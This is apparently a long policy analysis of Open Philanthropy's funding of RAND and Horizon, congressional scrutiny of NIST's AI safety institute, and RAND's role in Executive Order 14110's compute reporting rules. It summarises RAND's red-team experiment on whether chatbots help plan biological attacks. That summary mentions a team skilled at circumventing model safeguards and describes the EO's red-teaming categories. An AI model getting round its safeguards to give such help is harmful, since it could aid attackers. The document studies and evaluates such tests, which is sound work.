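|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | – | – |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Either model (average) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the models had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of these came close. The judges found no team's plan satisfactory. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models available in summer 2023.

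This result counts against the charge of fearmongering. RAND had taken money from a foundation that worried about this danger, and RAND's president had encouraged the research, yet it published a finding that made the danger look smaller. A think tank that wanted to frighten officials could easily have relied on its October version instead. One honest result does not rule out that the money influenced which questions RAND asked.

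### How the study measures up to the letter

The experiment's main weakness was its small sample. The researchers estimated that it could reliably detect only changes in viability of about 1.0 or more, over a quarter of the average score without a model, so it could have missed a modest benefit from using one. Detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would have taken a sample ten times as large.

Differences between teams were also much larger than differences between tools. The team with LLM A scored 1.23 points above the internet-only team in one scenario and 1.20 below it in another. To investigate this, Mouton and colleagues added three teams with unusual backgrounds. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they did badly. The third was skilled at getting around the models' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, but it succeeded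 mostly by reading published research carefully, not by using the model. Only four experts scored its plan, and they scored it without the formal discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The models' safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. The experiment therefore measured the help that two restricted products gave, which may differ from what the underlying models could provide. The researchers did not test models without safeguards or models fine-tuned for the purpose.

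Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised RAND for announcing that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack when it had studied only planning. RAND's newsletter on the results, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), used similarly confident language. The full report was more careful and stated that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Judged by the letter's standard that claims should match the evidence, RAND's publicity did worse than its research.

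Walsh also wanted RAND to name the models. Mouton and colleagues withheld the names because they did not want readers to draw conclusions about particular products, and they removed the methods that had got around the safeguards. Removing the methods is easier to defend, because readers have no legitimate need for instructions for misusing a chatbot. Without the names, however, other researchers cannot repeat the test or find out whether the next version is worse. The risk of misuse limits how far research in this field can meet the members' demand for reproducibility, though RAND was probably more secretive than it had to be.

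RAND had the work reviewed, but mostly by people with ties to RAND. The report lists three peer reviewers. One worked at RAND, another was an adjunct researcher there, and the third, a former head of operational testing at the Defense Department, had an adjunct post at a different institute. Bruce Hoffman, a Georgetown professor who also commented on the work, was a RAND adjunct too. Of the eight judges who scored the plans, two came from RAND and two from Gryphon Scientific, the organisations that had supplied all the players. The researchers did cite sceptics such as Andrew Ng, who called fears of an AI catastrophe "vastly overhyped". RAND's review was better than none, but less independent than review at a journal, where an editor picks the reviewers and can reject the paper.

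The report gives 36 biological attacks out of 209,706 terrorist attacks as 0.0001 percent, when the correct figure is about 0.017 percent. Another reader might have caught this small error, which does not affect the experiment.

Mouton and colleagues also disclosed little about their study's funding, which they attributed to "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". A reader cannot tell from this whether Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND paid for the study. Such a general reference to supporters only weakly meets RAND's commitment to disclose who funds its published research, which appears in the standard research integrity statement printed in the same report.

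The researchers had evidently noticed the committee's criticism, since they cited its press release in a footnote. They presented their method as a contribution to better ways of measuring AI risk. They had a good case for that claim because they used a comparison group, assigned teams at random, reported a result that went against the alarming reading, and gave the numbers needed to criticise it.

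OpenAI ran a similar experiment in which people worked alone on a single scenario, and found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Walsh reports that critics objected to OpenAI's statistical correction, which made it harder for a result to count as significant, because without it the model would have appeared to help. So two of the most careful early studies found little or no effect, but neither could exclude a moderate one.

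### What later studies found

The models of summer 2023 are long out of date, and RAND's researchers have since become more worried. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) held dialogues with three models released in 2024 by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They reported that all three gave accurate guidance for a laboratory task relevant to producing dangerous viruses, and concluded that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

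Brent and McKelvey also challenged the assumption, made in many safety assessments, that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and cannot easily put into words. They argued that models can describe more of this knowledge than the assessments allow, and pointed to a Norwegian extremist who had taught himself the difficult chemistry needed to build a bomb. If they are right, some existing tests lack construct validity in the sense the House members meant, but the error makes AI look safer than it is.

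The 2025 paper documented what models could tell a user, whereas the 2024 experiment by Mouton and colleagues measured whether access to a model improved people's plans more than the internet alone did. A model can give correct instructions without adding much to what a determined person could find elsewhere. The 2025 paper appeared in a RAND series for expert perspectives, and by the committee's standards its design is weaker than that of the earlier study, though the models it examined were far more capable.

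Other RAND researchers have reached similar conclusions, more cautiously. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, found that a language model could give relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. They graded the answers with software, which would make testing much cheaper, but said that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could begin to use specialised biological tools. This might reduce the expertise a user needs.

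All three studies come from RAND, so they cannot show that researchers in the field have stopped citing one another. They do show that the null result of January 2024 applied to particular models and is not grounds for general reassurance. They also strengthen the case for government testing. The members had asked for better evidence before NIST relied on outside claims, and the evidence was unlikely to improve without funding for larger studies.

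### NIST's reply and the missing award

NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo told Wired that the agency had received the letter and "will respond through the appropriate channels". NIST did not immediately answer Riotta's request for comment. It does not appear to have published a reply, so it is unclear what it told the committee or whether the members got the briefing they requested.

On 19 December, five days after the letter, NIST published a request for information on how to test AI models. Wired could not tell whether this was a response to the letter. It probably was not, or not mainly, because the executive order already required the testing guidelines NIST was seeking advice on. Asking for comments on guidelines also would not make a grant competition more open.

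No award from AISI to RAND is publicly known, but the available records are too incomplete to rule one out. NIST's *Measurement Science and Engineering (MSE) Research Grant Programs FY24 Financial Assistance Awards* lists 12 awards worth about $1.6 million in total, none of them to RAND. The list covers only one set of programmes in one year, so it would not include an award made to RAND by another route. It also omits a $6 million award to Carnegie Mellon University that NIST announced in September 2024 under the same programme, perhaps because the grant began on 1 October, the first day of the next fiscal year.

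The Carnegie Mellon award is the best evidence of how NIST later paid for outside AI research. It funded a joint centre for testing AI systems in support of NIST's AI Innovation Lab, which was separate from AISI. HigherGov's *CMU/NIST AI Measurement Science & Engineering Cooperative Research Center* records that the award went through the published call for applications, lasted two years and involved no plans to pass money on to other organisations. The House members had complained about taxonomies, measures and definitions, and the centre's tasks included all three: a taxonomy of threats to language models, better measures of robustness and "richer definitions of alignment, correctness, and intent".

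NIST made this award to a university through a public process, but the call for applications was broad. The programme behind it also supports work on nanotechnology, neutron research and greenhouse gas measurements, and NIST considered applications as they arrived instead of comparing them all after a deadline. Other universities could have applied, but the process was less competitive than a separate competition for a $6 million AI centre would have been.

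### The signatories' later support for the institute

The members did not try to stop AISI, and three of the six who signed the letter later supported giving it more money. On 22 February 2024, ten weeks after the letter, Stevens and Obernolte asked the House Appropriations Committee for an extra $10 million to establish the institute. The announcement from Stevens's office lists Lofgren among the other supporters, but not Lucas, Collins or Foushee.

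Four senators had already made the same request in January. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024), they expected NIST to hire staff, speed up its work on testing and "fund joint research partnerships". The House request also mentioned a research centre for advancing safety research. Stevens, Obernolte and Lofgren were thus willing to fund collaboration with outside researchers soon after questioning how NIST would select them. This suggests that they objected to the selection process rather than to the involvement of outside researchers.

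Politico reported that three of the senators, Young, Heinrich and Rounds, were among those with Open Philanthropy's fellows in their offices. A critic could see the fellows' influence in the request. But the House Science Committee had also taken such fellows, and its leaders wrote the letter criticising the field. It is unclear who was working there in December 2023, so this is only modest evidence that a fellow's presence did not determine what an office did.

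Chuck Schumer later announced $10 million for the institute. In March 2024, NIST asked for another $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, according to a funding letter from the advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025). Congress instead extended the agency's 2024 funding arrangements to September 2025.

Lucas also supported a federal role in testing AI. In September 2024 his committee approved nine AI bills (Tech Policy Press transcribed the debate). One would have created a centre to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. Another would have had NIST catalogue and evaluate how developers describe their systems' safety and other characteristics, a modest response to the complaint that the field lacked common standards.

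The institute continued under its new name after the change of administration. According to the law firm King & Spalding, NIST expanded its AI work with MITRE, another large nonprofit research organisation, through two centres, one for manufacturing and one for the security of critical infrastructure. In January 2026 a subcommittee held a hearing to prepare for renewing the National AI Initiative Act, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The six members had cited that law in their letter as proof of their long support for NIST's AI work.

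In December 2025, two years after the earlier letter, Lofgren and Stevens wrote another objecting that NIST had cancelled its award to SMART USA, a semiconductor research institute. They also accused the Commerce Department of breaking its commitments to industry and universities (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025).

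## How Open Philanthropy and its grantees defended their work

Open Philanthropy, Horizon and RAND did not dispute that the foundation's money had paid for people who advised the government on AI. They replied that the government badly needed technical help and that the foundation did not tell the people it funded what to say.

### The government's shortage of expertise

On 8 March 2023, a month before Open Philanthropy's first large gift to RAND for work on AI, Jason Matheny argued to a Senate committee that AI was outpacing government policy and that assessing it took expertise "concentrated in the private sector" (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). He proposed bringing company experts into government on short-term and part-time appointments.

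Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, was more wary of the companies. "We cannot rely exclusively on companies to govern important technologies", he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023. He thought this was the government's job because it answers to the public, but he also thought the government lacked the talent and independent advice to do it. He had seen the shortage of talent in 2019 while recruiting for CSET. Applicants who understood the technology had no policy experience, which made them risky hires, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

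A congressional office without an AI specialist still has to take positions on AI bills, so it will seek outside advice. AI companies have specialists, a stake in the answer and large lobbying budgets. If nobody else pays for expertise, officials will hear mostly from the firms they are supposed to regulate. On this view, a foundation that funds independent experts makes capture by industry less likely.

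Think tanks also regard advising officials as a normal part of their work. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND shares its "research, analysis and expertise with policymakers", according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND later said its researchers had contributed expertise to Biden's executive order because policymakers asked them to.

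This is a good argument for having more experts in government, but it doesn't show that one donor should pay for so many of them. The experts' ties to the companies also weaken it. Zwetsloot himself had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, and some fellows came straight from AI companies. He replied that former employees could be quite critical of a company because of what they had seen there. He also didn't think fellowships were a lasting solution, since the government needed this capacity "in-house, permanently".

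### Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding policy work

Open Philanthropy had explained its approach well before the controversy, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published when Joe Biden was president-elect. It opened with a story from 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a group that produced a report on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for the report's authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. One author, Ash Carter, then helped Senate staff draft a law that paid for securing and dismantling the weapons. The resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

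Open Philanthropy told the story of Nunn and Lugar's bill to show how much good technology policy could do, and said it was not suggesting that AI posed the same kind of danger. The story is also the best precedent for what its grantees did. Foundations paid for expert work, the experts met powerful officials, and one of them helped write the law. Barack Obama and Biden praised the result rather than objecting to it as donor influence. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because Nunn and Lugar had to persuade Congress to pass their bill, whereas a president can issue an executive order without a public debate or a vote.

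The same document explained why the foundation hesitated to campaign for particular policies. It often could not tell whether a policy would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. A numerical example showed why this matters to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to

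0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units,

and each unit costs $50,000. The foundation therefore favoured research, training and advice, which seemed less likely to backfire. It listed 37 grants made at least partly for AI governance, to recipients as different as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the World Economic Forum and RAND.

Open Philanthropy did not rule out advocacy. It said it would support goals it had come to believe in, and it counted "practice and influence" as part of the field it was funding. By late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, the head of its AI governance grantmaking, was much surer about regulation. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), posted under his username on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, he wrote that the leading AI companies needed substantial regulatory guardrails.

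Muehlhauser was mostly correcting what he saw as misconceptions among effective altruists, but several of his points also apply to the criticism from Washington. He wrote that the foundation's AI teams "spend almost no time directly advocating for specific policy ideas". They funded people who developed and debated policies, and some grantees pushed for nearly opposite ones. He said the foundation had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental premises, including whether AI posed catastrophic risks, and that most of its AI money had gone to developing talent and basic research.

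He also accused the leading AI companies of "creating enormous risks to humanity" and said grantees criticised them too rarely. He answered the suspicion that the foundation was protecting these companies partly by noting that groups it supported had proposed rules almost all of them opposed. When readers questioned how common criticism of the companies was, he posted examples from staff and grantees. Two of the writers turned out to work for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that the foundation had never funded, and he corrected the list.

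Open disagreement among grantees is good evidence that nobody dictated their positions. It is weaker evidence against Deborah Raji's complaint, which was about priorities. Two grantees can disagree about licensing while both spend their careers on catastrophic risk rather than on problems such as faulty facial recognition.

Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, published three months after Politico's article on RAND, listed the US executive order among the year's major events to which its grantees had "contributed". That fits Muehlhauser's account, in which grantees do the advocating, but it also means that the foundation counted their influence on the order as a success of its own funding.

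### Horizon's independence from its donor

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". The Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced the remark and Levine's explanation that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy and remained so until they could set up an organisation to pay the salaries. Zwetsloot similarly said that he had no nonprofit of his own at first, so the foundation agreed to incubate the project, which he ran independently.

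Levine was therefore denying that the foundation chose the fellows, not claiming that the programme had always been separate. The 2022 fellowship carried Open Philanthropy's name. The word "active" also leaves it unclear whether anyone at the foundation saw a list of candidates or had a chance to comment on it.

Zwetsloot described a process in which fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policymaking works. They then talk to offices and think tanks that might want them, and Horizon pays for a placement if both sides agree. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year in 2023, plus a stipend for health insurance. Zwetsloot wanted the pay to be high enough that people could take the job, but low enough to put off those who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

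Once a fellow has started, the host directs the work. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it took no policy positions, did not screen applicants for their beliefs, and ran a fellowship that was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". Its written fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Fellows have worked on projects that a donor interested only in AI catastrophe would have had little reason to choose. They have checked AI tools for unfair treatment and studied technology infrastructure in Africa, and one helped run the government's programme of free COVID tests and masks.

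An argument among effective altruists gives some support to Horizon's account. Some who care most about extinction have questioned whether Horizon is a good use of money, because it does not promote their view. A defender replied that Horizon had never claimed to promote it, and that only some fellows shared the worry. Donors would have had less reason to argue about this if Horizon had reliably placed people who held that view.

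But Horizon's rules cannot remove all of the donor's influence. A fellowship in AI and biotechnology will probably attract people who already worry about those technologies, even if nobody asks about their beliefs. A donor can also pay for the whole programme without breaking the fundraising policy, expecting that more specialists in government will, on balance, help its cause. Open Philanthropy had come close to saying this when it announced the original fellowship, saying it wanted to help people who shared its concerns.

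Horizon also said it had "many donors" from across the ideological spectrum. The Chronicle named two besides Open Philanthropy, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. This defence is fair by number of donors but much weaker by amount for 2023, when Good Ventures gave far more than any other donor on record.

### RAND's safeguards

RAND has the most formal protections. Its *Research Integrity* describes staff training, project screening for conflicts of interest, and mandatory disclosure. RAND also promises to publish its findings openly and name their funders.

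RAND's quality standards date from 1997, and RAND last revised them in 2022, before the disputed gifts. *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* lists six: engagement, inclusion, relevance, rigor, transparency and legitimacy. Reviewers apply them when a project starts, while it is under way and when it is finished. Researchers must represent competing views fairly, draw only conclusions that follow from their findings, and report their methods and sources of support. An early review might catch a question framed to produce the answer a sponsor wants, and a late one might catch a recommendation that the evidence does not support. In at least one case, the 2024 study of biological attacks, a worried donor's money did not prevent a reassuring finding.

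RAND's size also gives it some independence. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year, from more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of it and private companies less than 1%. The $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023 would be about 3% of that revenue. RAND could survive losing this donor, which was not obviously true of CSET.

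That percentage understates the gifts' potential effect, though. Federal clients usually pay for the studies they want, while RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new for our clients". That description fit advanced AI in 2023. A few million dollars that Matheny could spend as he chose would have made a much bigger difference to RAND's AI work than to its budget as a whole.

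Reviewers have difficulty catching this kind of influence because it affects which studies exist. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado reported that research agendas shaped by industry sponsors rarely matched public health needs. Unlike a drug company, a foundation may have nothing to sell, but it can also decide which questions receive money. Sunita Sah told the same workshop that disclosure improves advice only where professional norms put the client or the public first. Disclosure reminds conscientious advisers of that duty but has less effect on advisers who do not feel it.

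The safeguards also cover some kinds of work better than others. A long footnote in Matheny's Senate testimony described RAND's quality review and disclosure rules, then stated that the testimony was "not a research publication". Draft language or informal advice sent to an official might not count as a research publication either. If a RAND researcher helped with the executive order in that way, RAND's promise to review and publish its research would give the public little protection.

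A funder may also simply choose people who already agree with it. In his March 2023 testimony, Matheny was already asking officials to consider regulating AI and tracking the hardware used for it. The gifts that began in April cannot have produced those views, though Open Philanthropy had backed him at CSET since 2019. In explaining a 2024 gift to RAND, Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his earlier work on technology and security. The Washington Examiner, in an article otherwise critical of these ties, acknowledged that donors often support people who already share their views, and that Matheny's and Ben Buchanan's links to CSET did not prove that its donors dictated their opinions. Buchanan said he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

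Even without interfering, a donor affects which sincere people have a staff, a research budget and time to meet officials, and no rule against interference can detect this. The defence doesn't adequately address this problem, but the same is true of Carnegie's work in 1991 and of most philanthropy that touches on policy. The problem becomes serious when one donor dominates a field, because few others then fund people who disagree.

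### Supporters who had doubts

Muehlhauser accepted part of this criticism. He hoped several funders as large as Good Ventures would enter the field, and he said a mix of strategies would make it healthier. He recognised that some organisations preferred donors without the foundation's connections to AI companies and to particular grantees. Open Philanthropy had separately described its heavy reliance on one funder as a structural risk.

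VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reported deep concern among interviewees outside the foundation's circle about a billionaire-funded ideology gaining influence in Washington. Some of them still thought that AI's longer-term risks belonged in the policy debate.

Effective altruists disagreed about Politico's first article. Some thought it unfair, complaining that the reporter had demanded more of the movement's defenders than of its critics and had ignored years of writing on how likely an AI catastrophe was. Others replied that much of this writing was for insiders and relied on their assumptions, so outsiders could hardly be blamed for missing it. One commenter thought Open Philanthropy had tried not to use the fellows for selfish ends, but that a journalist could reasonably raise its ties to AI companies. The same person guessed that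 Horizon would look fairly ordinary beside other foundations and companies active in Congress and invited others to check, but nobody in the discussion did.

A harsher criticism concerned Moskovitz's control over the money. In an interview introduced in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), Habryka, who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation close to effective altruism, said Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. He said this restricted what Open Philanthropy could support, because a project had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation, however good it was. Other effective altruists described pressure to check with colleagues before speaking publicly, and one suspected that criticising Moskovitz could cost an organisation its funding.

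Muehlhauser confirmed a small part of this, saying that Good Ventures had told the foundation it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, that other donors had millions available for such work, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. He also rejected a critic's estimate that Good Ventures accounted for at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The critic offered to bet that the figure was above 90%, but conceded that it could be much lower for AI policy.

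These complaints are hard to check because they concern a funder's private reasoning. If they are right, the foundation tolerated disagreement about AI more easily than embarrassment. That would qualify Muehlhauser's defence, but it also fits poorly with the view that the foundation was directing an aggressive campaign in Washington.

### Unanswered questions and later changes

In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz asked RAND to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order before its release. He also asked who had joined RAND from the government since the order, and whose work at RAND another organisation had funded since January 2021. Answers would have helped to show whether Open Philanthropy's money had paid the people who worked on the order, but RAND does not appear to have published a reply. The Washington Examiner sought comment from Matheny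 in April 2026, but its article included none.

The foundation kept giving RAND money to spend at Matheny's discretion. The range of donors it worked with changed more. Muehlhauser said in November 2024 that it advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* called the work with other funders a major change of direction. The stated reason was that Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending its founders had planned, so the change was probably not a response to Congress or the press. Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025, more directly in response to concern about conflicts of interest.

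RAND's list of funders, updated in October 2026, includes Coefficient Giving as a source of unrestricted gifts of at least $100,000 but doesn't give the amount. Readers have to look for the amount on Coefficient Giving's own grant pages.

Horizon's more recent funding is harder to trace. Grantable lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and later recommends where it should go, so the tax filings name the charity but not the donor. RAND's list shows that Coefficient Giving has recommended gifts through the National Philanthropic Trust, but many other donors also use the trust, and the filings do not show who provided Horizon's $7.5 million.

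## Did RAND write the compute reporting rules?

RAND probably gave the White House draft language for section 4 of Executive Order 14110, which contains the compute reporting rules, but the public evidence does not show that it wrote the rules Biden signed. RAND acknowledges that its researchers helped with the order. The dispute is over how much of the text they supplied, and whether they were answering officials' questions or telling them what policies to pursue. Critics were most suspicious of section 4. Senator Ted Cruz compared the order with a RAND official's testimony to argue that RAND wrote the rules, but his comparison is mostly wrong.

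### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 placed separate reporting duties on developers and on the owners of computing clusters. Once a company was "demonstrating an intent" to build a potential dual-use foundation model, it had to report on an ongoing basis its training plans, the ownership and protection of its model weights, and its red-team results, along with any measures it had taken to meet safety objectives.

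The reporting requirement was due 180 days before NIST's guidance on red-team tests. To cover the gap, the text in the Federal Register told companies to hand over the results of "any" red-team testing they had conducted on four dangers:

- whether the model made it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could find and exploit weaknesses in software;
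- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- whether it could copy itself or spread.

A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, and section 4.2 did not tell it to run them.

The reporting duty for computing clusters applied to companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster.

The interim thresholds for reporting were:

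- for most models, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for training AI, from machines in a single data centre with networking of over 100 Gbit/s between them.

The networking condition distinguished machines that could train a single large model from a building full of computers doing unrelated jobs. Chips training one model together have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections leave them idle. The Secretary of Commerce was to consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, then replace all these numbers with permanent conditions and keep them up to date.

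A cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of full speed, it would take about 29 days. The same cluster could reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds at full speed, or less than 17 minutes.

A company with a smaller cluster could still train a model above 10^26 operations by taking longer, and would then have to report the model but not the cluster. The planned rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers' large training runs had a gap, because the interim test counted a run only if it both used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the cluster threshold. A foreign customer using a cluster half the threshold size could do the same training in about 23 days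 at full speed without meeting the test.

The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act. Their stated purpose was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and critical infrastructure. The cloud rules relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The emergency in this case was declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

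These rules were narrower than Cruz suggested when he wrote that section 4 let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model". Under the interim thresholds, a start-up training an ordinary model with 10^24 operations did not have to report it.

### Politico's account and RAND's answers

Cruz's letter to RAND of 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) gives the most detailed second-hand description of Politico's December 2023 article. Cruz wrote that Jason Matheny, RAND's president, had "openly admitted" days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. According to Cruz, Politico also reported that Jeff Alstott, RAND's senior information scientist, and other staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the Biden White House.

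Cruz wanted RAND's role to look large, so his summary needs checking against others. Best of AI, a news aggregator, also says Politico reported that RAND personnel were involved in drafting the reporting requirements. It says Politico's sources were an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. If that is right, Politico had better evidence than an anonymous source, because the recording would contain RAND's own description of its work. Matheny may have made his admission at that meeting, though neither summary says so.

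Other outlets retold the story less carefully. DailyAI wrote that RAND's consulting included "drafting the final documents", which goes beyond what Cruz alleged. Liberty Nation, a conservative website, wrote that the reporting rules nearly duplicated Open Philanthropy's "privacy priorities", where Best of AI has "policy priorities". These summaries establish that Politico reported written drafts from RAND, but not how many there were or how much of their text was kept.

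Liberty Nation quotes the AI researcher's main criticism, that RAND had been "the initial recommender for key provisions" when it should have been helping the administration "draft and implement its own priorities". The researcher thought this made RAND an "influence operation" and no longer a "technical assistance operation".

Whether RAND persuaded officials to track large training runs matters more than who wrote the text. If officials had already decided to track them and asked RAND where to set the threshold, RAND was giving technical help, even if officials copied its paragraph word for word. If RAND persuaded them to track training runs in the first place, it influenced the policy, even if White House lawyers wrote every sentence. Politico's finding about written drafts, as others report it, is consistent with both possibilities.

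RAND's statements do not settle which is true. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson described RAND's work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz thought this was an attempt to minimise RAND's role, but by the researcher's standard it came close to an admission.

In September 2025, a RAND spokesperson gave a different emphasis, saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis "in response to requests from policymakers". Fox News published the statement in *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI*, which George magazine reposted. The two statements can both be true, since an official who asks an open question about AI risk is inviting recommendations. The expertise and analysis could also have included draft text.

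The denial about Matheny is also consistent with what Cruz attributed to him, since a chief executive can tell colleagues that the organisation helped with an order without having worked on it himself. But the denial is narrow, because Matheny ran RAND and decided how to spend Open Philanthropy's gifts. The October 2023 gift probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting, so if either gift did, it was probably the one from April.

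Matheny had also long been interested in this kind of influence. Fox News quotes a 2017 speech in which he told effective altruists that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions", and that even fairly junior posts carried great influence. He said outside experts, including those at think tanks, could influence the government too. The speech is good evidence of what he hoped to achieve, but he gave it six years before the order.

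Sella Nevo, who directed RAND's Meselson Center, told VentureBeat that Politico had used a "conspiratorial tone" about ordinary work, since giving policymakers research and analysis "is literally what we do". He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or had known about it, though their work might have indirectly influenced parts of it unrelated to security.

Nevo could speak for only one small centre out of dozens at RAND. His denial does not cover Alstott's dealings with the White House, although VentureBeat names Alstott as one of his co-authors on a RAND report about protecting model weights.

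Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). Dated meeting records and drafts would be much better evidence than either side's description, because they could show whether RAND or the White House first suggested each provision. The statement to Fox News a year later answered the question about RAND's role in one sentence.

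### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

Cruz's other evidence was Alstott's public testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, 41 days before Biden signed the order. Alstott had recommended six actions, and Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six". In a footnote, Cruz told readers to compare the two documents but did not set out the comparison himself.

Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, argued that the government needed to oversee AI at each stage, from hardware through training to release. He said nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published the weights. He also told senators that existing models could assist people without state backing with biological attacks that would cause pandemics. RAND's own experiment four months later did not support so strong a claim.

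| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Require owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced AI chips) to report them, secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Required reports, with a higher threshold. Did not require security. Planned customer checks for foreign users only | Partial |
| Require developers of frontier models (perhaps over 10^26 operations) to keep them secure during and after training | Used the same number, but required developers only to describe their security | Partial |
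| Require independent assessment before and during training and before release, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Required developers to report red-team results. Provided no independent assessor and no power to hold back a model | Slight |
| Create a safe harbour for companies and agencies to share safety and security problems | Nothing equivalent | None |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and devices to check their customers | Encouraged customer screening, and made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that follow the government's framework | Partial |
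| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for its potential to cause disease | Covered screening in the same framework, with no length threshold and no general requirement | Partial |

The order adopted none of the six in full. It contained weaker versions of four and little of the third. Cruz's claim is accurate only if "captures" means "deals with the same subject", and even then the order lacks the safe harbour.

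Alstott's proposal and section 4.2 differ most on independent assessment. His proposal was close to licensing, and he compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. An assessor would judge whether a model, or its spread, threatened national security, and developers might have to hold back an unsafe model until they fixed it. Section 4.2 would not stop a company from releasing a model the day after reporting alarming test results.

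Section 4.4 of the order came closest to Alstott's proposal. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to study how AI might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and then to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training, release and use of risky models, although Alstott had already proposed his own.

If RAND had controlled the text, it would probably have kept its most ambitious proposal. The omission is only modest evidence that the White House acted independently, though. RAND's researchers may have proposed something milder to officials than Alstott proposed to the Senate, or government lawyers may have doubted that the president could impose such a review without Congress.

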